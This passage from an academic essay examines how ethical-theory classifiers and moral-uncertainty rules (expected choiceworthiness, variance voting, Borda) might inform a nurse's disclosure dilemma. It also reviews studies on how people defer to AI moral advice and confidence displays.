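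Suppose instead that the patient hasn't asked, and that the news might make her abandon a treatment she needs. A note could appeal to consequences, duties and character in the same proportions as before and get the same three numbers, but a consequentialist may now favour silence while a deontologist still favours disclosure.

A dilemma can also arise when the distribution has zero entropy. If a note covers only consequences, the classifier may give consequentialism a probability of 1, but consequentialists can still disagree about what to do. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own results, might keep quiet because this patient would then finish her treatment. A rule utilitarian might disclose because patients would stop trusting nurses if staff generally hid bad news. A longer list of subtheories would separate these two views, but some dilemmas, such as conflicts between Ross's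 duties, arise within a single subtheory. High entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a dilemma.

### What a verdict requires

To reach a verdict, we need to know how each theory ranks the nurse's options and how much is at stake according to that theory. We also need a rule for combining the theories. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) treat this rule as a separate choice. They give a language model a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning and ask it to select the relevant ones before it decides. One category on the list is ethical theories. Another is ways of handling moral uncertainty, which include committing to one framework, following the most probable theory, maximising expected value, and choosing the option whose worst case is least bad.

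The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If $C(T_i)$ is a person's credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ under that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of the option is

$$EC(a)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a)$$

Suppose a member of the hospital's ethics committee has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three families. The nurse can tell the patient today, next week when she is calmer, or after the treatment ends. The values below are invented.

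| | Credence | Today | Next week | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Deontology | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | 4.2 | **6.2** | 5.0 |
| With deontology's values tripled | | **10.2** | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| With consequentialism's values doubled | | 4.2 | 9.2 | **10.0** |

The sum for telling her next week is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.2, so this is the best option.

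The last two rows show that this result depends on how we scale each theory's values. Those values usually represent only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. We can multiply all of one theory's values by the same positive number, or add a constant to them, and they still represent the same theory, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Yet tripling the values for deontology makes it best to tell the patient today, and doubling those for consequentialism makes it best to wait until the treatment ends, so any of the three options can come out best with the same credences and rankings.

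### Comparing what is at stake

Rescaling would cause no trouble if all theories shared a unit of value, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that they always do. If killing one person would save fifty, a rights-based theory forbids the killing and utilitarianism requires it, but it isn't obvious whether killing is a greater wrong under the first theory than refusing to kill is under the second.

Finding something that two theories agree on does not always give a fixed exchange rate between their units of value. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but they agree with utilitarians that saving two people with equally good lives is twice as good as saving one. We could therefore try to set the exchange rate by treating the value of saving the second person as equal under both theories. Suppose a drug gives each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian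 values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving the second adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, saving the second still adds 9 units for the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian units.

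Some theories rank actions but give no measure of how much worse one is than another. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of those two differences is larger.

The main objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that ethical theories lack a common scale. A related worry is fanaticism. According to *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), theories that assign very high stakes to most situations can dominate the decision, which arguably makes the rule unsuitable for automated agents.

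MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can still make a principled choice when theories share no unit. They propose "variance voting", which rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, then takes the credence-weighted sum. This is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. In the nurse's example, the standard deviation is 4.1 for all three theories, so the original values need no rescaling and the option of telling her next week wins. Tripling deontology's values would triple their standard deviation, so the rescaling would cancel the change.

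Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range instead, so that every theory's best options count as equally good and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every act at either extreme. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which all wrong acts are about equally wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. With equal ranges, one lie would count as just as bad as that outcome, so she shouldn't lie even to a murderer who has come for her family. Equalising the variance reduces this effect, because a theory whose values cluster at the two extremes has a large variance for its range.

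Both methods work badly when applied to a single decision, because a theory on which the choice hardly matters gets as much weight as one on which it is grave. Avoiding this would require equalising the theories over a wide range of possible decisions, so we would need to know how each theory evaluates many options that the nurse doesn't have.

### Following one theory or taking a vote

The simplest alternative is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which here means telling the patient after the treatment. Its main attraction is that it requires no comparison of stakes. The main objection is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the theories. If the committee member splits the 0.5 for consequentialism evenly between act and rule utilitarianism, each gets 0.25 and deontology leads with 0.3. The recommendation then changes to telling the patient today, even if both kinds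 of utilitarian would wait until the treatment ends.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend this approach, reply that two theories count as versions of the same one if we are certain we will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues respond that anyone's credence in a single theory would then be tiny. Someone might have a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ only in rare cases. This person would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions recommended something else.

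We could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. Splitting a theory then makes no difference, but the rule still ignores how seriously wrong each option would be if it weren't right. Williams notes that the same approach fails when we are uncertain about facts. In a standard example, a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. The first is sure to help the patient somewhat. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill them, but the doctor doesn't know which. The first drug is certainly not the best of the three, yet the doctor should prescribe it. Telling the patient next week is a similar compromise. It has only a 0.2 chance of being the best option, but it comes first or second under every theory.

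Voting methods can find such compromises without measuring stakes. Under the Borda rule, an option's score for each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We weight these scores by credence and add them up. Telling the patient next week wins with 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 0 for telling her after the treatment and −0.4 for telling her today.

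The main objection to the Borda rule is that it ignores how much better one option is than another. Suppose one theory values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible theory on the same scale values them at 0, 9 and 10. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie, although the second option is nearly the best on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only for theories that do no more than rank the options.

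They reject a rival family of voting methods, which choose any option that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, because becoming more confident in a theory can then produce a result that is worse according to that theory. In their example, a military commander becomes more confident in a theory that ranks plan D above plan B, and this changes the winner from D to B.

### Leaving moral uncertainty out

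Williams rejects the assumption behind all these rules, that uncertainty about values should affect what a person ought to do. On his view, the nurse should take account of the chance that the news will cause a panic, since that is a question of fact. But if deontology is correct and requires her to tell the patient today, she ought to do so, however confident she is in consequentialism. Williams assumes that moral ignorance, unlike ignorance of ordinary facts, does not excuse a person.

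The obvious objection is that this gives no guidance to a nurse who doesn't know which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which factual and moral uncertainty are hard to separate. Someone is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons, and she doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual uncertainty mattered, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

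Williams can reply that he distinguishes what someone ought to do from what a person who wants to be moral is rationally required to do, given that person's doubts. MacAskill and colleagues are asking the second question, since they define the appropriate option as the one a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer. The two views are therefore compatible, but a hospital would have to decide which question its system should answer.

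Critics also object to the second question. They think a good nurse cares about her patient, and that wanting to do "whatever is right" is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she can care about both. She might also be unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty here, and that uncertainty isn't fetishistic.

### Why the classifier's output is not a credence

Every rule that weights theories needs credences in them. Using the classifier's probabilities as those credences would make the verdict depend on how a note is worded, because the probabilities do. Suppose a note that stresses the risk of panic gets 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and one that stresses the hospital's duties to the same patient gets 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With the values in the table, telling her after the treatment is best under the first note, and telling her today is best under the second. The nurse could get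 either recommendation by choosing how to describe the case. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because both distributions may describe their notes correctly.

One possible defence is that the weights should vary from case to case. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue for this in *Accounting for Context*, though for reasons unrelated to wording. They treat the credence in each theory as the share of a population that endorses it, then adjust the credences to the circumstances. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. Because the robot cannot reliably predict how many people will need the insulin, they cut the weight of utilitarianism from 0.6 to about 0.13 for the left room but keep it at 0.6 for the right.

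Szabo and Modgil prove that using different weights for different options can violate the very weak condition that the combined ranking should place one option above another if every theory does. In their example, they replace deontology with two-level utilitarianism, whose followers normally obey rules but calculate consequences in unfamiliar situations.

| | Weight for left | Value of left | Weight for right | Value of right |
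|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 2.2 | | **2.61** |

Both theories favour the left room, but the combined verdict favours the right room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think this is necessarily a fault.

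There is reason to think it is one, because the reversal depends on where two-level utilitarianism's zero lies, which is often arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both of the theory's values leaves the gap between the rooms unchanged, but the sums become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The reversal could not happen if both rooms had the same weights. An unreliable forecast also makes it less certain what will happen to the insulin, so it should affect the values that a utilitarian assigns to the options, but it doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. Developers would run into the same problem if they classified a separate description of each option and used the outputs as weights.

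### An early implementation

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that avoids this mistake. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa, one each on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of the ETHICS benchmark. Each copy scored the available acts, and the system divided each copy's scores by their standard deviation before adding them together. All three theories had the same weight in every case. They justified the equal weights with a survey of philosophers in which support for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics was 32%, 31% and 37%.

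On everyday moral questions from the same benchmark, the combined system was 82.3% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model, 71.5% for the deontological one and 77.1% for the virtue model. A majority vote among three classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated errors would be right 84.5% of the time. The improvement could therefore come simply from averaging out errors, whatever the models had learned about ethics.

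Takeshita and colleagues compared the system with Delphi on 16 pairs of acts, using the judgements of three doctoral students in philosophy. The system matched the students' judgements on 14 pairs, and Delphi matched them on 13. In this test, the system may have been little more than a majority vote, because with only two options, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size for every theory, which removes all information about stakes.

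The scores were also weak measures of choiceworthiness. The deontological model's score was the probability that an act was permissible, but an act can be almost certainly wrong without being a grave wrong, such as stealing a pen. The virtue model picked the most probable of 695 character traits and used the emotional tone of that word as its score. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers who rated the utilitarian data considered the well-being of the person in the sentence rather than of everyone affected.

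The system wasn't tested on dilemmas, where the choice of combining rule would matter most. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two thought that neither would help anyone else, because the systems gave no reasons.

### Dilemmas as mixtures

Weighted sums treat a dilemma as a mixture of separate considerations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether language models represent dilemmas this way. The study used six moral foundations, which are psychological categories such as care, fairness and authority rather than ethical theories. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, and the probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal space. Further probes gave a direction for each of the 15 possible conflicts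 between two foundations. In one conflict between care and authority, a nurse gave a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would have meant hours more agony.

If a dilemma were only a mixture of its two foundations, its direction would lie in the plane that their directions define. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of it did:

$$S=\left\|\text{proj}_{\text{plane}}\,\hat w_{\text{dilemma}}\right\|^2$$

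Here $\hat w_{\text{dilemma}}$ has length 1, so $S$ is 1 for a pure mixture and 0 if the dilemma has nothing in common with either foundation. $S$ averaged about 0.12, which is 2.7 times the figure for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. The other 88% lay outside the plane, and using all six foundations explained little more. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension itself.

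That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The dilemmas were short narratives and the sentences about single foundations were plain statements, so much of the remainder probably reflects style, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and errors in estimating its direction would mostly fall outside the plane. Such effects can be large. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the foundations' directions in a larger model from two different sets of texts, the two directions for the same foundation had a cosine similarity of at most 0.21, or a shared component of at most about 4% when squared, even though no dilemma was involved. We therefore can't conclude from an $S$ of 0.12 that conflict adds something new.

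The study still suggests a test for theory classifiers. A text in which care and authority support the same act could get the same even split as one in which they conflict, although only the second is a dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson compared dilemmas with neutral sentences but not with stories in which the two foundations agree. Researchers could add a story of similar length and style in which the nurse relieves the patient's pain by following the protocol. If a probe could reliably distinguish such stories from the dilemmas, including for pairs of foundations it hadn't seen in training, there would be better evidence that the model represents the conflict as well as the two foundations.

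## Reporting the result without false confidence

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on the nurse's note about the withheld diagnosis, and a ward manager sees only "Consequentialist, 61%" on a screen. Several small steps produced that line, and each removed information that would have been useful to the manager.

| Step | What remains | What the manager can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier returns its output | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Who labelled the training cases, and what question they answered |
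| The developer sharpens it | 0.61, 0.26, 0.13 | That consequentialism originally had only half the probability |
| The program keeps the largest figure | Consequentialism, 0.61 | That deontology was the runner-up |
| The screen shows a percentage | "Consequentialist, 61%" | What the 61% is a percentage of |

The sharpening uses the temperature Aijaz and colleagues chose, 0.6. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't resolve conflicts between theories and only collapses to the best fit. The manager would see the same line whether deontology had all of the remaining 39% or shared it equally with virtue ethics. The output never contained a verdict on the nurse, but nothing on the screen makes this clear.

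"Consequentialist" could also describe the note, the nurse, the act or the software. The manager might conclude that the nurse acted rightly, that a system based its advice on consequences, or that the matter is settled. The user experiments described below tested the effects of AI advice and of displayed confidence, not of theory labels, so they are only indirect evidence about these mistakes.

### Taking the label as approval

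The name of a theory can sound like an endorsement because it links the act to a respectable school of thought. If the manager reads it as "the system sides with the nurse", their own judgement may well shift.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing. When ChatGPT gave the advice with an argument, 70% of those advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice attributed to a human "moral advisor" had about the same effect, although people who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way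 out of a dilemma. Nobody in the experiment judged the case without advice, so the results don't show whether advice for or against pushing moved people more.

The effect is smaller in everyday situations. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people considered problems such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after a stranger offers $300. They answered once, chatted with an AI system, and answered again after it recommended the selfish option. Recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none, and across those two groups the average answer moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough".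 People could easily defer to advice that only names an ethical theory, because the name looks like a reason even though it doesn't state one.

Explanations may matter more when the advice contradicts generally accepted norms. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people saw answers of this kind to moral dilemmas. An AI model that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as a human majority did.

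Following such advice isn't always a mistake. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had 187 people, including scholars and clergy, compare GPT-4's advice with the New York Times ethics columnist's. They found the two about equally useful. But that advice was about what to do, which a theory label doesn't address.

Exposure to one theory can also change how people approach later cases. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. Afterwards, the deontological group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the utilitarian group on deontological inclination and 0.98 lower on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues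 call this decay slight, though the first gap shrank by about two fifths.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a smaller experiment with 53 people, also found shifts that lasted two weeks, and the participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The effect may depend on the ethical theory behind the advice. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that deontological advice reliably changed people's choices but utilitarian advice hardly did.

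One line on a screen is a much weaker influence than the chatbot in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where each person had about 49 exchanges with it. But a manager might see such lines every day for years. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in the military, points out that most experiments on moral advice from machines involve a single encounter in a laboratory.

### Taking the label as the system's reason

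The hospital might also use the classifier to audit another AI system. If a language model advises the nurse to wait and the classifier labels its explanation consequentialist, the manager may infer that the model recommended waiting because of the consequences.

Samway and colleagues' results give a reason for doubt. In their self-driving-car dilemmas, models gave more consequentialist reasons when they explained a decision afterwards than when they reasoned first. The consequentialist share minus the deontological share was 0.052 before the decision and 0.230 after it. Because the two shares add up to one, 52.6% of the reasons given before the decision were consequentialist, compared with 61.5% of those given after it. The paper's abstract describes the earlier reasoning as favouring deontology, but on average it was almost evenly balanced.

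The decisions changed too. On a scale from 0, for always saving the smaller group, to 1, for always saving the larger, the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they explained afterwards. They saved more people in the condition where their stated reasons were less consequentialist. Reasons given before the decisions also correlated more strongly with them than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning given first is a more faithful guide to how the model decides, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this.

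The experiment compares two ways of asking, so it doesn't show whether a model's explanation of a decision misrepresents the reasoning behind it. To test that, researchers could let a model reason and decide, hide the reasoning, ask it to explain the decision, and compare the theory labels of the two texts. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the stated reasons produced the decision. Changing the facts of the case would be more informative. If the model still advises the nurse to wait after researchers remove any risk of panic, that risk probably didn't determine its advice.

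The label also depends on whose categories the auditor uses. Samway and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as a deontological reason, but Aijaz and colleagues put it under virtue ethics. An explanation that the nurse was protecting a frightened patient could get either label, even if everyone agreed on what caused the model's output.

### Taking the label as a settled answer

A single firm answer can hide disagreement among people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models chose between two patients who needed the only available kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. People chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time, but the models did so 0.24% to 6.19% of the time.

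The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin, which people used in most scenarios but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. On another set of choices, designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen, so their firm answers were not a reliable guide to the majority view.

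A single person might also answer consistently, so comparing one model with many people may seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put every case to the same model, so its answers would replace those of many people. This is a good reason to worry about using such a model, but it doesn't show that the model is more decisive than an individual. The coin-flip results are better evidence of that. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

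Training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whose answers were coin flips. The models then began to choose the coin, but over 60% of their coin choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable. If people flip a coin in a fifth of cases more or less at random, even a model that has learned the rate can't predict which cases those will be. Still, a model that chooses the coin more often doesn't necessarily choose it in the right cases.

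Readers may stop expressing doubt once they see an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, and the AI system was usually wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later one, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with AI advice, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, the share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1%.

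Film trivia has right answers, and people may be more careful about a patient. But "I don't know" can be a well-informed response in the nurse's case, so discouraging it could do more damage there.

The percentage may add to the effect. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's guess about which colour of dot was more numerous, together with its confidence. The participants had to judge whether the guess was correct. Li and Steyvers describe how people convert a displayed confidence $c$ into a perceived accuracy $v$ with the formula

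$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is a person's general trust in the system and $w$ is how strongly they respond to the displayed figure. The average starting values were 0.60 for $b$ and 0.69 for $w$. With these values, a person who sees 61% treats the answer as about 71% likely to be correct. The ward manager could therefore overestimate a figure that the developer had already raised from 50%.

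Other evidence supports this, though the effects are modest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system's certainty was high. A student project at the University of Montana, *Adults more readily trust confident AI and humans*, found that 128 adults tended to believe a confident speaker over an uncertain one on both factual and moral questions, but less strongly on moral ones.

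### Sending uncertain cases to people

Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a person should consider any case whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Only about 15% of their cases had a top-1 confidence above 70%, so a confidence threshold of 70% would refer about 85% of cases to a person, most of which would already have the right label.

That workload might be worthwhile if the purpose were moral deliberation rather than checking labels. But then the developers would need evidence that the referred cases are morally harder, and low confidence in a theory label isn't evidence of that.

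Sharpening can lift a top probability of 0.6 past the threshold, which reduces the number of cases to review but adds no knowledge. A hospital with overworked reviewers could cut its backlog this way and appear to have a more certain classifier. It would be more honest to decide how many cases staff can review and refer the least certain ones up to that number. Temperature would then matter much less, because it changes the order of cases far less than it changes their probabilities.

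No such rule catches confident errors. If the classifier gives deontology 95% because a note mentions the "duty doctor", the note never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers also never see notes that are easy to label but morally difficult, such as one in which the nurse withholds the diagnosis only "because the news would have caused a panic". The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the confident cases. If 5% of their labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The hospital also needs a way to find the morally difficult cases that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as letting nurses and patients request a review.

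Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, replace the percentage with three levels of uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, the system warns the user and recommends an expert. When it is medium, the system gives a partial answer and a source to check, and when it is low, a full answer with a disclaimer. One way they suggest to set the level is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see how much its answers vary. In the kidney study, the models gave nearly the same answer every time, so this method could assign low uncertainty to choices that divide people.

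Reviewers may also defer to the label if they see it before judging the case, so they should write down their own view first. This won't remove the label's influence, because people in Landes and colleagues' experiment also answered before they saw the advice and still changed their answers. But it will leave a record of how often reviewers move towards the label.

### The case for one label

Someone running a busy ward can't study a full report on every note. A single label takes a second to read, and the hospital can easily count labels and attach a procedure to each. Atf and Lewis add that people often misinterpret probabilities, so a precise distribution may confuse more than it informs. They tested their alternative in simulated scenarios, not on users, but people's trouble interpreting probabilities is well documented.

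Overstated confidence can even improve people's decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it should have been, because they followed its advice more often. People can also learn to discount exaggerated confidence figures. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people shown an overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

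Both results depend on a known right answer. Li and Steyvers told people after every trial whether they had judged the system correctly, and people learned from that feedback. The ward manager can find out whether readers agreed with the system's label, but not whether the system was right about the nurse. Relying more on a system improves decisions only if the system is right more often than the person using it. The label "Consequentialist" also leaves open whether anyone should speak to the patient, so it doesn't give the manager a decision to follow.

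An accuracy figure next to the label wouldn't help much either, because a manager could easily take "89% accurate" as a score for moral judgement. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, and only ten examined whether a judgement was reasonable. The paper argues that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare with.

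It's reasonable to want a simple message, but a short one can name more than one theory. "Mainly consequences, also duty; no verdict" takes little longer to read than "Consequentialist, 61%". More text isn't always better, though. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who got an explanation of the system's uncertainty were about as confident as those who got no explanation.

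Developers can test which display works better. They could randomly assign ward managers to read a note with no output, with the single label, or with a fuller message. They could then ask all the managers whether the nurse acted rightly and whether the case needs more discussion, and ask those who saw an output what it means. If managers who see the single label approve of the nurse more often than those who see no output, they are reading the label as a verdict.

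### A report on the nurse's note

The report below uses the original output, before sharpening, and all its details are invented. In this version of the case, the nurse writes that the news could make the patient abandon her treatment and that the consultant asked the nurse to wait.

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| What the figures mean | Of 100 trained readers, about 50 would probably name consequentialism as the main theory in the nurse's defence, 30 deontology and 20 virtue ethics. The figures do not measure whether she acted rightly or which theory is correct. |
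| Who labelled the training notes | Forty nurses and ethicists from three hospitals. No patients took part. |
| Model uncertainty | On earlier notes, the forecast differed from readers' actual choices by 12 percentage points on average. Only 15 training notes concerned a withheld diagnosis. Paraphrasing this note moved the figures by up to 6 points. |
| Human disagreement about the theory | Of 20 new readers, 11 named consequentialism as the main theory, 6 deontology and 3 virtue ethics. Fourteen of them marked more than one theory. |
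| Human disagreement about the act | Asked whether the nurse was right to wait, 8 of the same readers said yes, 9 said no, and 3 said they knew enough but nothing settled it. |
| What each theory recommends, according to an ethicist | Consequentialism: wait until the treatment ends, if the risk of her abandoning it is real. A rule utilitarian may disagree, because patients need to trust nurses. Deontology: tell her today. Virtue ethics: tell her next week, when she is calmer. |
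| Whether the question has a settled answer | Unclear. The note does not say whether the patient has asked for her results, and finding out may settle the matter. If it does not, there may be no fact about how much peace of mind outweighs the chance to plan. |
| Next step | Ask the patient how much she wants to know, then refer the case to the ethics committee. |

The first row gives a count of readers rather than a bare percentage because people reason better with frequencies, as Atf and Lewis note. The hospital should also attach the wording of the labelling question, the version of the classifier and the format of the note. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recommend reporting such details alongside uncertainty because a model's moral judgement can change with how someone presents the case.

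A little evidence suggests that people shown conflicting recommendations don't just pick the one they like. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Most people rated the refusal as neither good nor bad, and they stayed close to neutral in most conditions when they then saw two opposing judgements side by side. But when an AI system approved of the refusal and a human didn't, they leaned towards the AI. The hospital should therefore avoid attributing one theory's recommendation to software and another's to a person.

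Twenty extra readers per note would be too expensive for routine use, so for most notes the two rows on human disagreement would have to read "not collected". The hospital shouldn't fill them with the classifier's own figures. The ward manager's screen could show a short version with a link to the rest: "The nurse appeals mainly to consequences and also to duty. Ethical theories disagree about what she should do. This is not a verdict."
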